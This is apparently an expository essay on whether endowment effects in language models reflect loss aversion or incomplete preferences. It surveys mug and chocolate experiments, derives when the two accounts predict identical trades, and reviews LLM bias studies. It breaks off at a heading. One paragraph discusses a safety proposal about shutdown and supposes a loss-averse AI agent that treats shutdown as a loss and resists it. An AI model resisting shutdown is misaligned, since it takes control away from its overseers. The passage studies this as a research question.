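# Testing whether endowment effects in language models come from incomplete preferences or from loss aversion

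## The endowment effect and its two explanations

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one already owns it. Economists usually measure it by comparing willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest price at which an owner would sell, with willingness to pay (WTP), the highest price at which a non-owner would buy. For a cheap object, textbook theory implies that the two should be nearly equal, but in experiments WTA is often at least twice WTP. Researchers have since reported similar gaps in language models' answers, and sometimes gaps in the opposite direction.

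Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, name two leading explanations of the gap. Under loss aversion, giving something up matters more to people than getting it, so their preferences change with what they have. Under preference imprecision, or incompleteness, people's preferences stay fixed but leave some pairs of options unranked, and people who cannot rank two options keep the one they have.

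### Mugs, pens and chocolate

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) reports the best-known experiment. The experimenters gave coffee mugs, which cost $6 at the campus bookstore, to every other student in a Cornell University class of 44. Each of the 22 owners marked on a list the prices at which they would sell, and the other 22 students marked the prices at which they would buy. The experimenters worked out the price at which supply met demand. They ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one round, chosen at random.

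Mugs were assigned by seat, so about half should have started with people who valued them less than potential buyers did, and about 11 should have changed hands. The numbers of trades in the four rounds were 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. Pens traded slightly more often, with 4 or 5 trades a round against the same expected 11.

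The same students had earlier traded vouchers that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum. Those markets produced 12, 11 and 10 trades where theory predicted 11, so neither confusion about the rules nor the effort of trading explains the results with mugs. Haggling doesn't explain them either. In a later version with 59 students, the experimenters drew the price at random so that nobody could gain by misstating a value. The median owner still asked for $5.75, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25.

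Another version separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to buy. Kahneman and colleagues split 77 students into sellers, who had a mug, and buyers and "choosers", who did not. At each price, choosers picked between receiving a mug and receiving the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same two outcomes, a mug or cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The median buyer would pay $2.87, so most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from the sellers' reluctance to sell.

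*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) tested for the effect without using money. Knetsch gave mugs to one class at the University of Victoria and large Swiss chocolate bars to another, and later offered each class the other good in exchange. To trade, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. A third class, which was given neither, chose between the two.

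| Class | Students | Ended with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the mug | 76 | 89% |
| Started with the chocolate | 87 | 10% |
| Started with neither | 55 | 56% |

Based on the third class, about 44% of the mug holders and 56% of the chocolate holders should have wanted to swap, but only about one in ten in each group did.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion starts from a reference point, the position from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. The usual formula, as Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) set it out, multiplies losses by a coefficient λ and also bends the curve with an exponent that captures attitudes to risk. Without the bend, the simplest version is:

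- v(x) = x, if x is a gain
- v(x) = λx, if x is a loss

There is no loss aversion when λ = 1. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reviews the evidence and puts λ at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money.

Suppose a mug is worth m dollars to someone as a gain. A chooser compares two gains and takes the cash at any price above m. A seller compares a gain of money with the loss of a mug, and so accepts only prices above λm. A buyer will pay up to m/λ if the payment feels like a loss, and up to m if it doesn't. If we take the choosers' median of $3.12 as m, the sellers' median of $7.12 implies a λ of about 2.3, and buyers who felt their spending as a loss would have stopped near $1.37. The buyers' median was $2.87, which fits the view of Kahneman and colleagues that people don't experience ordinary spending as a loss. But when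 the experimenters repeated the design with 117 students and left the price tags on, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers, and those buyers do seem to have felt the payment as a loss.

Loss aversion affects swaps in the same way. If λ is 2, someone who owns a mug will trade it for chocolate only if they value gaining the chocolate more than twice as much as gaining the mug, and the same rule applies in reverse to someone who owns chocolate. A person who mildly prefers mugs will therefore keep whichever of the two they receive.

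### Incomplete preferences and the rule of staying put

A person with complete preferences can say of any two options that one is better or that they are exactly equally good. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs with neither verdict. The standard way to model this replaces the single utility function, which gives each option one number, with a set of them, U:

x ranks above y only if u(x) > u(y) for every u in U.

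Each function in the set represents one acceptable way of trading off what matters about the options. If some functions favour x and others favour y, then x and y are incomparable.

Two options can be incomparable without being equally good. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, suggests that a person might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from roughly $3 to roughly $7. If the person were indifferent between the mug and $5, meaning they considered them equally good, they would choose the money as soon as it rose to $5.50. But a person who finds the two incomparable can still be undecided at $5.50, even though $5.50 is clearly better than $5. The extra 50 cents is a sweetener, a small and unambiguous improvement to one option, and it settles the choice only if the person was indifferent.

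Incomparability alone doesn't determine what a person will do, because people have to choose even when they can't rank their options. An endowment effect requires a further rule. Under the usual one, which comes from the economist Truman Bewley, a person leaves the status quo, the option they have or will get by doing nothing, only for something they rank above it. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, derived models of choice that favour the status quo from axioms, with ordinary rational choice as a special case. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, describes people with conflicting attitudes who approve a change only when all those attitudes agree on it.

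The rule produces the familiar gap between WTA and WTP for Gal's mug. A holder sells only above $7, where every utility function favours the money, and a non-holder buys only below $3, where every function favours the mug. WTA is therefore the top of the range of valuations and WTP is the bottom. This leaves a $4 range in which neither trades, even though owning the mug hasn't changed anyone's valuation of it.

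### The case for each

Tversky and Kahneman (1991) hold that preference itself depends on the reference point, so a person's indifference curves, the lines that join equally good bundles of goods, change with their starting position. The comparison of sellers with choosers is good evidence for this, since the two groups faced the same outcomes and differed only in their starting point. Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study in which half of a class of 63 received pens. Later, 56% of the pen owners chose a pen over two chocolate bars, compared with 24% of the others, yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive. A natural interpretation, which Kahneman and colleagues adopt, is that ownership makes a thing more painful to give up but no more appealing. However, the ratings would also be unchanged if people had a fixed ranking and a habit of keeping what they have.

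In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects on methodological grounds to theories in which preferences change with every change in holdings. He argues that such theories turn the same person with different endowments into a set of distinct agents, so many properties of preference can no longer be tested and there is no way to say whether a trade left the person better off. Incomplete preferences allow one unchanging ranking, under which keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest and there is no reason to expect it to fade.

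Keeping what one has can serve self-interest, because arbitrary choices between incomparable options can add up to a loss. A person with Gal's range might swap $6 for a mug, since neither ranks above the other, and later swap the mug for $4 for the same reason. Each swap looks harmless, but together they cost $2. Refusing both prevents this loss. This is only a limited argument for staying put, because a casual trader might equally go from $4 to the mug to $6, and someone who remembered having had $6 could refuse just the last swap. Staying put is one safe policy among several, and whether a given agent follows it has to be tested.

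The philosopher Kevin Dorst explains the endowment effect by how people answer questions about price. He argues that people asked for the most they would pay should name a sum they definitely would pay, which lies at the low end of a vague range. People asked for the least they would accept should name a sum they definitely would accept, which lies at the high end. The gap between the two prices is then no more surprising than the gap between the last clearly red patch and the first clearly yellow one on a colour chart. Dorst adds that incomparability fits some of the related findings. The gap vanishes for vouchers with a fixed cash value, and it shrinks when the two goods are alike or when people have trading experience. He grants that incomparability does not explain why people come to think better of what they were given.

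The voucher results don't favour either explanation, however. Kahneman and colleagues had already written that loss aversion also requires some ambiguity of value, which arises when a good and money share no common measure. The two explanations can predict the same refusals to trade.

More direct evidence from people is mixed. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found that 39% of their subjects expressed incomplete preferences over monetary gambles, which they could distinguish from indifference. Lewandowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chapman and others in which the WTA–WTP gap correlated at most weakly with measures of loss aversion. Gal reports contrary evidence from a 1994 experiment by Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes, who asked for ranges instead of single prices: the largest amount a person definitely would pay, the smallest they definitely would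 not, and the same for selling. If imprecision fully explained the gap, the buying and selling ranges should have overlapped, but the buying range tended to lie well below the selling range. Gal replies that these ranges don't measure the absence of a clear preference between two options. His objection is fair, but it leaves his own account without a direct measurement.

Both causes can operate at once, and Lewandowski and colleagues build a model that contains both. For a buyer, they separate the highest price at which the person prefers buying from the lowest price at which the person is confident that not buying is better. The distance between these prices measures imprecision. They do the same for a seller, except that the seller owns nothing at the start and takes on an obligation to pay out, as a short seller does. This removes ownership from the comparison, and they attribute the part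 of the gap between buying and selling prices that imprecision doesn't explain to loss aversion.

Other causes could produce the same behaviour. People may grow attached to a thing because it is theirs. They may also keep what they have out of inertia, even when nothing is at stake. In Gal's experiment, over 85% of 110 students declined to swap an imagined quarter for one from a different mint. And people may reason from market prices, with owners asking what the shop charges and buyers looking for a bargain. In *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) argue that results like Knetsch's have been wrongly taken as evidence for prospect theory, the theory of choice that includes loss aversion.

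### How a language model yields a choice

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A researcher can put Knetsch's question to a model by writing that the model has a mug, offering chocolate in exchange, and asking it to answer A (keep) or B (swap). The mug does not exist, so the model's endowment is only a sentence in the prompt.

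Inside the model each possible answer gets a score, z. If A and B are the only candidates, the probability of A is

P(A) = exp(z_A/T) / [exp(z_A/T) + exp(z_B/T)]

where T is the temperature, a setting that the researcher controls. The software then draws an answer at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose A scores one point higher than B. At a temperature of 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 2 it is 62%. At temperature zero the software always takes the higher score, so the same one-point lead yields A every time. A weak lean can therefore pass for a firm preference, and the share of "keep" answers means little without the temperature.

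Knetsch's 89% is a share of different students, each of whom answered once. If a model answers "keep" in 89 of 100 samples, the share means something different, because the samples are repeated draws from a single distribution. We can't tell from them whether the model ranks the mug higher, can't rank the two items, or is responding to the letter A.

The scores come from training in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which includes much human haggling and very probably accounts of the mug experiment itself. In later training, they reward some kinds of reply over others, which can change the probabilities a lot. For example, it can make a model more decisive or teach it to say that it has no preferences. An endowment effect in a model may therefore come from how the model weighs options, from imitation of what people write,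 or from the later training.

### Why the difference matters

The two explanations predict different trades once the situation changes. If a model keeps the mug because of loss aversion, it should have a definite ranking of the mug and the chocolate when it owns neither, and a small bonus added to one option should settle any close choice. If the two are incomparable for the model, it should stay undecided after both changes. Someone who lets a model buy, sell or negotiate for them would want to know which behavior to expect.

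The difference also affects whether others can exploit the model. As the book *Money-Pump Arguments* explains, a money-pump argument tries to show that a kind of preference is irrational because an agent with it would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. An ordinary endowment effect offers some protection, since an agent that buys only below $3 and sells only above $7 is hard to exploit. A reversed effect is dangerous because an agent that buys at $7 and sells at $3 loses $4 each time it does both.

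A trader can exploit a loss-averse agent if wording alone can move the agent's reference point. Suppose the agent holds a mug, values a mug and a chocolate bar at $3 each as gains, and weights losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). The trader persuades it to regard the chocolate as rightfully its own. Keeping the mug now counts as a gain of 3 and a loss of 6, for a total of −3, while swapping for a fee f counts as −2f, so the agent will pay up to $1.50 to swap. The trader then persuades it that the mug is rightfully its own and charges it again to swap back. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows the status quo rule is immune to this, because it accepts only trades that every one of its utility functions favours and so can never return to where it began with less money.

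Some proposals in AI safety depend on agents with incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that developers could keep AI agents from resisting shutdown by training them to lack a preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. This lack of preference has to persist when one outcome is made slightly better, a change known as sweetening. A merely indifferent agent would then prefer the improved outcome, whereas an agent that found the two incomparable would still have no reason to give anything up for either. A model that keeps its mug might be showing that such preferences arise in practice, but it might instead be loss averse. A loss-averse agent whose reference point is to go on running would count shutdown as a loss and might give up a lot to avoid it.

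## Why refusals to trade cannot separate the two explanations

Suppose a language model refuses to sell a mug for less than $5, but refuses to pay more than $2 for the same mug when it doesn't have it. Loss aversion and incomplete preferences both explain these refusals. More generally, it follows from the definitions that for any loss-averse chooser of the simplest kind, a chooser with some set of incomplete preferences would accept and refuse exactly the same swaps, whatever the goods and whatever they both start with.

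### The derivation

Take a swap and list what it changes. For each attribute i, such as mugs or dollars, let zᵢ be the amount the holder would gain, with a minus sign if the holder would give it up. Let wᵢ be the weight the holder puts on gaining one unit. A loss-averse holder works out the total

w₁g(z₁) + w₂g(z₂) + …

where g(z) is z for a gain and λz for a loss, with λ at least 1. The holder accepts the swap if the total is above zero.

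g(z) is always the smaller of z and λz. Multiplying by λ makes a positive z larger, so the smaller number is z, and makes a negative z more negative, so the smaller number is λz.

It follows that wᵢg(zᵢ) is the lowest value of vᵢzᵢ for any weight vᵢ between wᵢ and λwᵢ. The holder's total is then the lowest total that any combination of such weights can give. The lowest total is above zero exactly when all the totals are, and so:

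**A loss-averse holder accepts a swap exactly when every weighting between w and λw approves it.**

Under the unanimity rule of incomplete preferences, a holder trades only if every utility function in the set U favors the trade, and each weighting is one of these functions. A loss-averse holder has only one set of weights and one loss-aversion coefficient, λ, but its trades look the same.

A reversed endowment effect cannot separate the two explanations either. If λ is below 1, so that losses count for less than gains, g(z) is the larger of z and λz. The holder then accepts any swap that is an improvement under at least one weighting. An agent with incomplete preferences that trades whenever it is undecided would do the same.

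A loss-averse agent whose reference point is always its actual holdings accepts the same swaps as an agent with incomplete preferences that keeps what it has when it prefers neither option, so the two are equally safe from a money pump.

### A mug worth $2 to $5

Suppose an agent has a set of utility functions under which a mug is worth anywhere from $2 to $5. If the agent trades only when all of these functions favor the trade, its willingness to pay (WTP) for the mug is $2 and its willingness to accept (WTA) is $5.

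A loss-averse agent that values the mug at a single figure, m, and counts money paid as a loss sells above λm and buys below m/λ. If λm = 5 and m/λ = 2, then m = √10, or about $3.16, and λ = √2.5, or about 1.58. For any two prices with WTA above WTP, m is the square root of their product, and λ is the square root of the ratio of WTA to WTP. Loss aversion can therefore fit a gap of any size unless other evidence constrains λ. If the agent doesn't count money paid as a loss, the $5 and $2 prices imply a value of $2 and a λ of 2.5.

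A mixture of the two explanations can also fit the prices. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) gives an example that combines a λ with uncertainty about what a mug is worth. If the highest value is γ times the lowest, the ratio of WTA to WTP is γλ². Our two prices fix this product at 2.5 but don't determine γ and λ separately. For example, a range of values from $2.40 to $4.17 with a λ of 1.2 also produces a WTP of $2 and a WTA of $5.

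Comparing several goods helps a little. If one λ applied to everything and payments counted as losses, the ratio of WTA to WTP would be the same for every good, but it varies. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite Horowitz and McConnell's review of 45 studies, in which the ratio was highest for public and non-market goods, lower for ordinary private goods and lowest for forms of money. They also cite Weaver and Frederick, who found that the gap shrank when people learned of a market price between the usual WTP and WTA, and grew when that price was very high or very low. Uncertainty about value explains both patterns naturally, while loss aversion can explain them only if λ varies with the good and with what people have just been told. This counts against loss aversion but doesn't rule it out, because the derivation still holds when each attribute has its own λ.

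### Where the match breaks down

Incomplete preferences can produce every loss-averse pattern of this simple kind, as well as some patterns that loss aversion of this kind cannot. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a mug is worth $2 or $5 but is certain that a chocolate bar is worth exactly as much as a mug. It will swap its mug for the chocolate and one cent, because the trade is an improvement under every one of its utility functions. A loss-averse agent that buys either good at $2 and sells either at $5 counts the lost mug as 5 and the gained chocolate as 3.16, so it needs more than $1.84 on top. Accepting the cent is therefore evidence against loss aversion over mugs and chocolate as separate attributes, while holding out for more than $1.84 is consistent with both explanations.

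Even accepting the cent isn't decisive, because a defender of loss aversion can reply that the relevant attribute is "small treats", and the agent lost none. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) object to the theory's freedom in choosing attributes. They argue that, outside simple choices among goods, the attributes that matter to a chooser are private information, and that some, such as a job's location, are hard to put on a numerical scale.

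The match also depends on g being made of two straight lines. Loss aversion usually comes with diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of an agent for whom gaining a mug counts as 1 and losing one as 2, while gaining t dollars counts as t^0.8 and losing them as twice that. Starting with nothing, this agent chooses a mug and $100 over $103. Once it has the mug and the $100, it gives up the mug for another $3, because the first few dollars of a new gain count the most. It therefore leaves its status quo for the $103 it had turned down.

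With the same numbers, the agent will sell a mug for $3 in an ordinary sale, since 3^0.8 is about 2.41 and the loss counts as 2. It will do so three times in a row if its reference point moves after each sale. But it will refuse $9 for three mugs at once, because 9^0.8 is about 5.80 and the loss counts as 6. No fixed ranking of holdings, complete or incomplete, can produce this combination, because three steps up a ranking must end higher than they began. In principle, then, refusals to trade can distinguish incomplete preferences from *curved* loss aversion. Masatlioglu and Ok note that all the estimates they know of show some curvature in people. The curvature is usually mild, though, and a test would have to look for this inconsistency on purpose.

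The reference point may be what an agent expects rather than what it has. Suppose the loss-averse agent, with a mug worth $3.16 and a λ of 1.58, fully expects to sell the mug for $3. Keeping the mug then counts as a gain of $3.16 and a loss of 1.58 × $3, or $4.74, so it sells. If it had expected to keep the mug, it would have refused anything below $5. Its holdings are the same in both cases, so a rule of sticking with one's holdings can't explain the difference, but a rule of sticking with the expected outcome can. With that rule, incomplete preferences and loss aversion again predict the same choices. This matters for prompts because a text that tells a model it owns a mug may also tell it that it has come to market to sell.

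Because the two explanations make the same predictions about so many swaps, a single result can contradict both. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) tested for status quo bias using options with known and unknown odds. They found a bias only when the odds were known for one option and unknown for the other. They say that neither the loss aversion model nor Bewley's model of incomplete preferences predicts this result.

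### Models that combine the two

An agent that can't rank two options doesn't have to keep the one it has. It may have a rule that completes its preferences by turning unranked pairs into definite choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a cautious rule. Their chooser has a set of utility functions, works out what each change is worth in money under each function, and goes by the lowest figure. If a mug may be worth $1 or $2, the lowest figure for buying it is a gain of $1, and the lowest figure for selling it is a loss of $2. The chooser's WTP is therefore $1 and its WTA $2, although each utility function treats gains and losses alike. A chooser that went by the highest figure would show the reverse of the endowment effect.

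Lewandowski and colleagues describe caution here as pessimism, and caution in Bewley's model as inertia, the rule of staying put. A pessimist can always rank the options, so its choices look complete.

Agents with incomplete preferences can also look loss averse. Suppose a cautious chooser considers a mug worth between $2 and $5. It values a change of x dollars and k mugs at the smaller of x + 2k and x + 5k, which is x + 2k if it gains mugs and x + 5k if it loses them. A loss-averse chooser uses the same formula if it values a mug at $2, has a λ of 2.5 for mugs and treats gains and losses of money symmetrically. The two therefore agree on every choice among riskless changes in mugs and money, whether or not they own anything to begin with.

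Gambles can distinguish the two explanations. The cautious chooser and the loss-averse chooser both take $2.50 over a mug. Now suppose they choose again, but with a coin toss. On heads they get the option they picked, and on tails they must hand over a mug. If the cautious chooser picks the mug, the gamble is worth 0 to it, because the gain and loss cancel out whatever a mug is worth. If it picks the $2.50, the gamble is worth −$1.25 in the worst case, where a mug is worth $5. So it switches to the mug. The loss-averse chooser still prefers the money (−$1.25 against −$1.50) if it averages over the two outcomes. The cautious chooser's switch shows that it was never sure the money was better. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use this idea to recover the underlying incomplete ranking. In their approach, an agent is sure that one option is better only if it still prefers that option no matter what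 third gamble both are mixed with.

When a chooser's caution is milder, the gap between its buying and selling prices can understate how incomplete its preferences are. Qiu (2016), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, models a chooser that averages over its utility functions but gives extra weight to the bad cases. In Qiu's example, an item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the chooser would pay about 0.4 for it and sell it for about 0.6. The prices differ by only about 0.2 while the possible values differ by 1, so reading the range of values off the prices, as we did for the mug, would make it look too narrow.

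Qiu also ran an experiment in which 92 students could mix two payments instead of picking one. Each student set the probability of getting €20 in a month rather than a sum between €11 and €20 immediately. Under standard expected utility theory, only someone who is indifferent between the two payments has a reason to mix them. Qiu classed only 16 of the students as having complete preferences, which could not have been found from acceptances and refusals alone.

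Incompleteness can also come from reference dependence itself. Bleichrodt (2007), in *Reference-dependent utility with shifting reference points and incomplete preferences*, studies choosers whose reference point varies between decisions and is always one of the available options. Suppose such a chooser's reference point is the $10 it has, and it turns down both a mug for $8 and a pen for $7. Its refusals don't show which deal it thinks is worse, so *Reference-dependent expected utility with incomplete preferences* (Bleichrodt, 2009) treats the two deals as unranked from that reference point. Bleichrodt stresses that this differs from the usual kind of incompleteness, which reflects indecision, confusion or lack of information. The chooser might easily rank the two deals if it could not keep the $10.

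The two explanations mostly don't conflict when an agent is choosing whether to swap its endowment for something else. If we see only which swaps it accepts, we can describe simple loss aversion as either of Mandler's alternatives, changing preferences or incomplete ones. The explanations do conflict once the agent faces choices in which it can't keep what it has, or in which something other than a trade reveals how it weighs losses.

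### Where the predictions differ

The table lists six explanations of the same two prices, a WTP of $2 and a WTA of $5. In every row, utility is linear in money, and an agent with a loss-aversion coefficient λ also applies it to losses in a bet. The row on summed preferences follows a model by Masatlioglu and Ok, in which an agent that owns nothing adds up its utility functions and chooses the option with the highest total. In this row, the agent gives equal weight to its lowest and highest values for the mug.

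| Explanation | Owning neither, takes cash over the mug | Win needed to offset an even chance of losing $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, payments count as losses | Above $3.16 | $15.81 |
| Loss aversion, payments don't count as losses | Above $2 | $25 |
| Incomplete preferences, staying put | Above $5, undecided from $2 | $10 |
| Incomplete preferences, completed by caution | Above $2 | $10 |
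| Incomplete preferences, completed by summing | Above $3.50 | $10 |
| Both, with a λ of 1.2 | Above $4.17, undecided from $2.40 | $12 |

When an agent owns neither option, loss aversion gives a definite switching point, while incomplete preferences leave a range of indecision. The two explanations also differ for choices between two goods. Giraud's *On the interpretation of the WTP/WTA gap as imprecise utility* gives axioms under which one good ranks above another only if its WTP exceeds the other's WTA. If a pen has a WTP of $1.20 and a WTA of $3, its range overlaps with the mug's and neither good ranks higher. A loss-averse agent with those prices and a λ of 1.58 values the pen at about $1.90 and the mug at $3.16, so it takes the mug. However, as the table shows, an agent that completes its preferences also has a definite switching point, so finding one doesn't establish loss aversion.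 Finding a real range of indecision is good evidence of incompleteness.

The predictions also differ when the reference point is something the agent can't keep. Suppose an agent has lost two mugs and can have either one mug or $4 in compensation. If a mug is worth $3.16 and λ is 1.58, each missing mug counts as −5. Taking one mug back leaves a total of −5, and taking the money leaves −10 + 4 = −6, so the agent takes the mug. If its reference point had been owning nothing, it would have taken the $4. An agent that only stays put when undecided has no reason to let the lost mugs affect its choice. Masatlioglu and Ok's model includes a related principle, that a status quo so bad that the agent would leave it for any alternative shouldn't affect which alternative it picks. They concede that this may be too strong, since someone's current job in New York might affect their choice between Boston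 and San Diego even if they are sure to leave. A cautious chooser would also take the mug, because its formula evaluates changes from the reference point, as loss aversion does.

The remaining option is to measure λ separately, usually with bets that offer an even chance of a gain or a loss. If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, agents with a higher λ should show a larger endowment effect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that the Chapman study found no positive relationship between the two in any of four large representative samples, and that a sizable fraction of people showed an endowment effect but no loss aversion in bets on the same good. Two other studies they cite found a mild positive correlation in particular groups.

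In a companion experiment to their model, Lewandowski and colleagues asked 92 students whether they would certainly buy, sell or issue a lottery ticket at various prices, certainly would not, or were unsure. The gap came entirely from imprecision for some students, entirely from loss aversion for others, and from both for a third group. It was positively correlated with the measure of loss aversion, but that measure is itself part of the gap, so some correlation is expected. The students were also not paid according to their answers. The method gives only upper and lower bounds on how much of the gap comes from loss aversion. In a numerical example from the theoretical paper, loss aversion accounts for between 1.90 and 3.56 of a gap of 5.22, or roughly 36% to 68%.

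Bets are also an imperfect measure of λ. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a cautious chooser may turn down an even bet just because it is unsure how quickly the value of extra money diminishes. Suppose it thinks the right exponent could be 0.25 or 0.5 for gains and, separately, 0.25 or 0.5 for losses. In the worst case, an even chance of winning or losing $16 has a gain that counts as 2 and a loss that counts as 4. The chooser refuses the bet, although its set of utility functions as a whole treats gains and losses alike. They also cite work by Oprea suggesting that an important part of what looks like loss aversion in bets is a response to complexity. A high λ measured with bets is therefore weaker evidence for loss aversion than a λ near 1 is against it.

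## What tests on language models have found so far

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models for endowment effects by asking them for prices, offering them swaps and labelling one of two options as the status quo. Most wanted to know whether models share human biases, so their designs rarely separate loss aversion from incomplete preferences. In these tests, some models kept what they already had, some preferred change, and some asked less for an object than they would have paid for it.

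### Coins, fruit and the status quo

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, a story about a coin collector who found an extremely rare coin two years ago and has just found the only other one, which is identical. A museum asks for one of the coins, and the model has to say which one the collector will give away. GPT-3.5 chose the newly found coin in 37 of 40 trials, as did 34 of 40 people who read the same story. The researchers started a new chat for each trial and alternated the order of the coins in the question, so a habit of naming the first option can't explain the result. They avoided prices because ChatGPT tended not to answer questions about money, and they told it to pretend to be an agent that could do anything.

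Neither explanation directly accounts for the collector's choice to give away the newer of two identical coins. The collector owns both, so under simple loss aversion the loss is the same either way. Incomplete preferences matter only when the utility functions rank the options differently, and they can't do that when the coins are identical. Loss aversion could explain the choice if the collector's reference point still included only the older coin, because giving away the new one would then merely cancel a gain. But we could equally suppose that the status quo still includes only the older coin. The rule of staying put would then explain the choice too, and the two explanations would again make the same prediction.

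Attachment is a simpler explanation. GPT-3.5 may just have learned how people write about keepsakes. When the researchers asked for reasons, the model's most common one was the older coin's sentimental value, and 22 of the 40 people mentioned attachment, nostalgia or a sense of connection.

Suri and colleagues assume that a language model can't be loss averse, and they suggest that patterns in language may contribute to such biases in people. If loss aversion is a feeling, they may be right that models can't have it. But λ only measures how much losses count relative to gains in a set of choices, so we can estimate it for anything that makes choices.

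A swap between two different goods is closer to Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) gave a language model profiles of six small-scale societies and told it to answer as a member of each. They ran two bargaining games 100 times per society, but for the endowment effect they showed the model pictures of two goods and reported one example, in which a simulated member of the Aché of Paraguay refused to swap guava for palm pith. They offered this as a demonstration of a method for piloting field studies. It can't establish an endowment effect, because a simulated Aché who started with palm pith might have swapped it for guava, and the refusal would then show only a taste for guava.

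The largest study also tested for status quo bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases on 20 models. They wrote templates and had GPT-4o fill them with details from 200 management scenarios. In the status quo test, a manager chooses between two options, and the text presents one of them as the status quo. A second version presents the other option as the status quo. A model has a status quo bias if it favors the status quo option both times. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores indicate the bias found in humans.

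The average score was strongly negative, and GPT-4o's was −0.43. The models tended to favor whichever option the text presented as the alternative. Loss aversion and the rule of staying put both predict a score of zero or above, so this result counts against both as general accounts of how these models choose. Moving the label controls for any preference between the options, but not for what the label implies. A manager who has to decide whether to change something may infer that the current arrangement isn't working, and much business writing recommends change.

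This is also only a partial test of defaults. The model has to select an answer, so we can't tell what it would do if saying nothing kept the status quo.

### Selling prices below buying prices

Several researchers have asked models for both selling and buying prices. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a summary published by the Wharton School, covers six preregistered experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experimenters asked each model to play a research participant and collected 1,000 answers per condition at a temperature of 1. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse of the human endowment effect. GPT-4 was biased in all six experiments, and its only reported reversal was in an experiment on a different bias, so its endowment effect was presumably in the same direction as the human one.

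Training data could still have caused the reversal, although the summary argues that this is unlikely because human text should produce biases in the human direction. Human text includes shop prices, second-hand listings and advice on fair dealing as well as the behavior of mug owners, and later training changes the model again. The 1,000 answers make the direction nearly certain for the wording tested, but they are little evidence about other wordings. The summary gives the direction of the effect but not the prices, so we can't work out what λ or what range of values would fit them.

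Malberg and colleagues also compared WTA with WTP. A model stated the least it would accept for an asset it owned and the most it would pay for the same asset, choosing each answer from 11 percentages between 0% and 100%. The score is WTA minus WTP, divided by the larger of the two, so a WTA of 60% and a WTP of 50% give 0.17. GPT-4o's average score was about 0.06, and the endowment effect ranked 27th of the 30 biases by average score. The average could be small because WTA equalled WTP in most tests, or because WTA was higher in some scenarios and lower in others, so that the scores cancelled out.

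The most detailed evidence comes from *Sparks of Rationality*, in which Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1, Olmo3-7B and two sizes of Qwen3, all open models of modest size. Some of these can write out their reasoning before they answer. The goods were small everyday items, such as a mug, a notebook, a pen, a USB drive and an umbrella, each with a short neutral description. In the selling prompt, the researchers told the model that it had just been given the item and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the buying prompt, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum price it would pay. They required a single dollar figure as the answer and ran the models at temperature zero.

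WTA was below WTP in every model they tested. For Qwen3-4B, the average selling price was $5.17 and the average buying price was $7.89.

Tak and colleagues suspected the model might treat selling as a way to get rid of something, so they tried two other selling prompts, one in which the owner had bought the item and now wanted to be rid of it, and one in which the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. They also repeated the questions while pushing the model toward sadness or disgust, either through the prompt or by adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to its internal activations. The table shows average prices for Qwen3-4B in dollars.

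| Emotion | Sell, wants to be rid of it | Sell, gift with a willing buyer | Sell, original wording | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 4.13 | 5.17 | 7.89 |
| Sadness, by prompt | 3.75 | 4.59 | 4.45 | 7.44 |
| Sadness, by vector | 5.23 | 3.97 | 5.21 | 9.95 |
| Disgust, by prompt | 2.53 | 3.97 | 3.18 | 4.82 |
| Disgust, by vector | 3.28 | 3.48 | 4.12 | 10.14 |

All 15 selling prices are below the buying price in the same row. Tak and colleagues say that the gift wording produced higher selling prices than the wording about getting rid of the item, and it did in four of the five rows. But in the no-emotion condition the difference was only 29 cents, and both new wordings produced lower prices than the original. If an urge to get rid of the item had been holding down the original price of $5.17, the gift wording, which describes a willing buyer for an unexpected gift, should have raised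 the price, but it fell to $4.13.

### Why neither explanation fits the reversal

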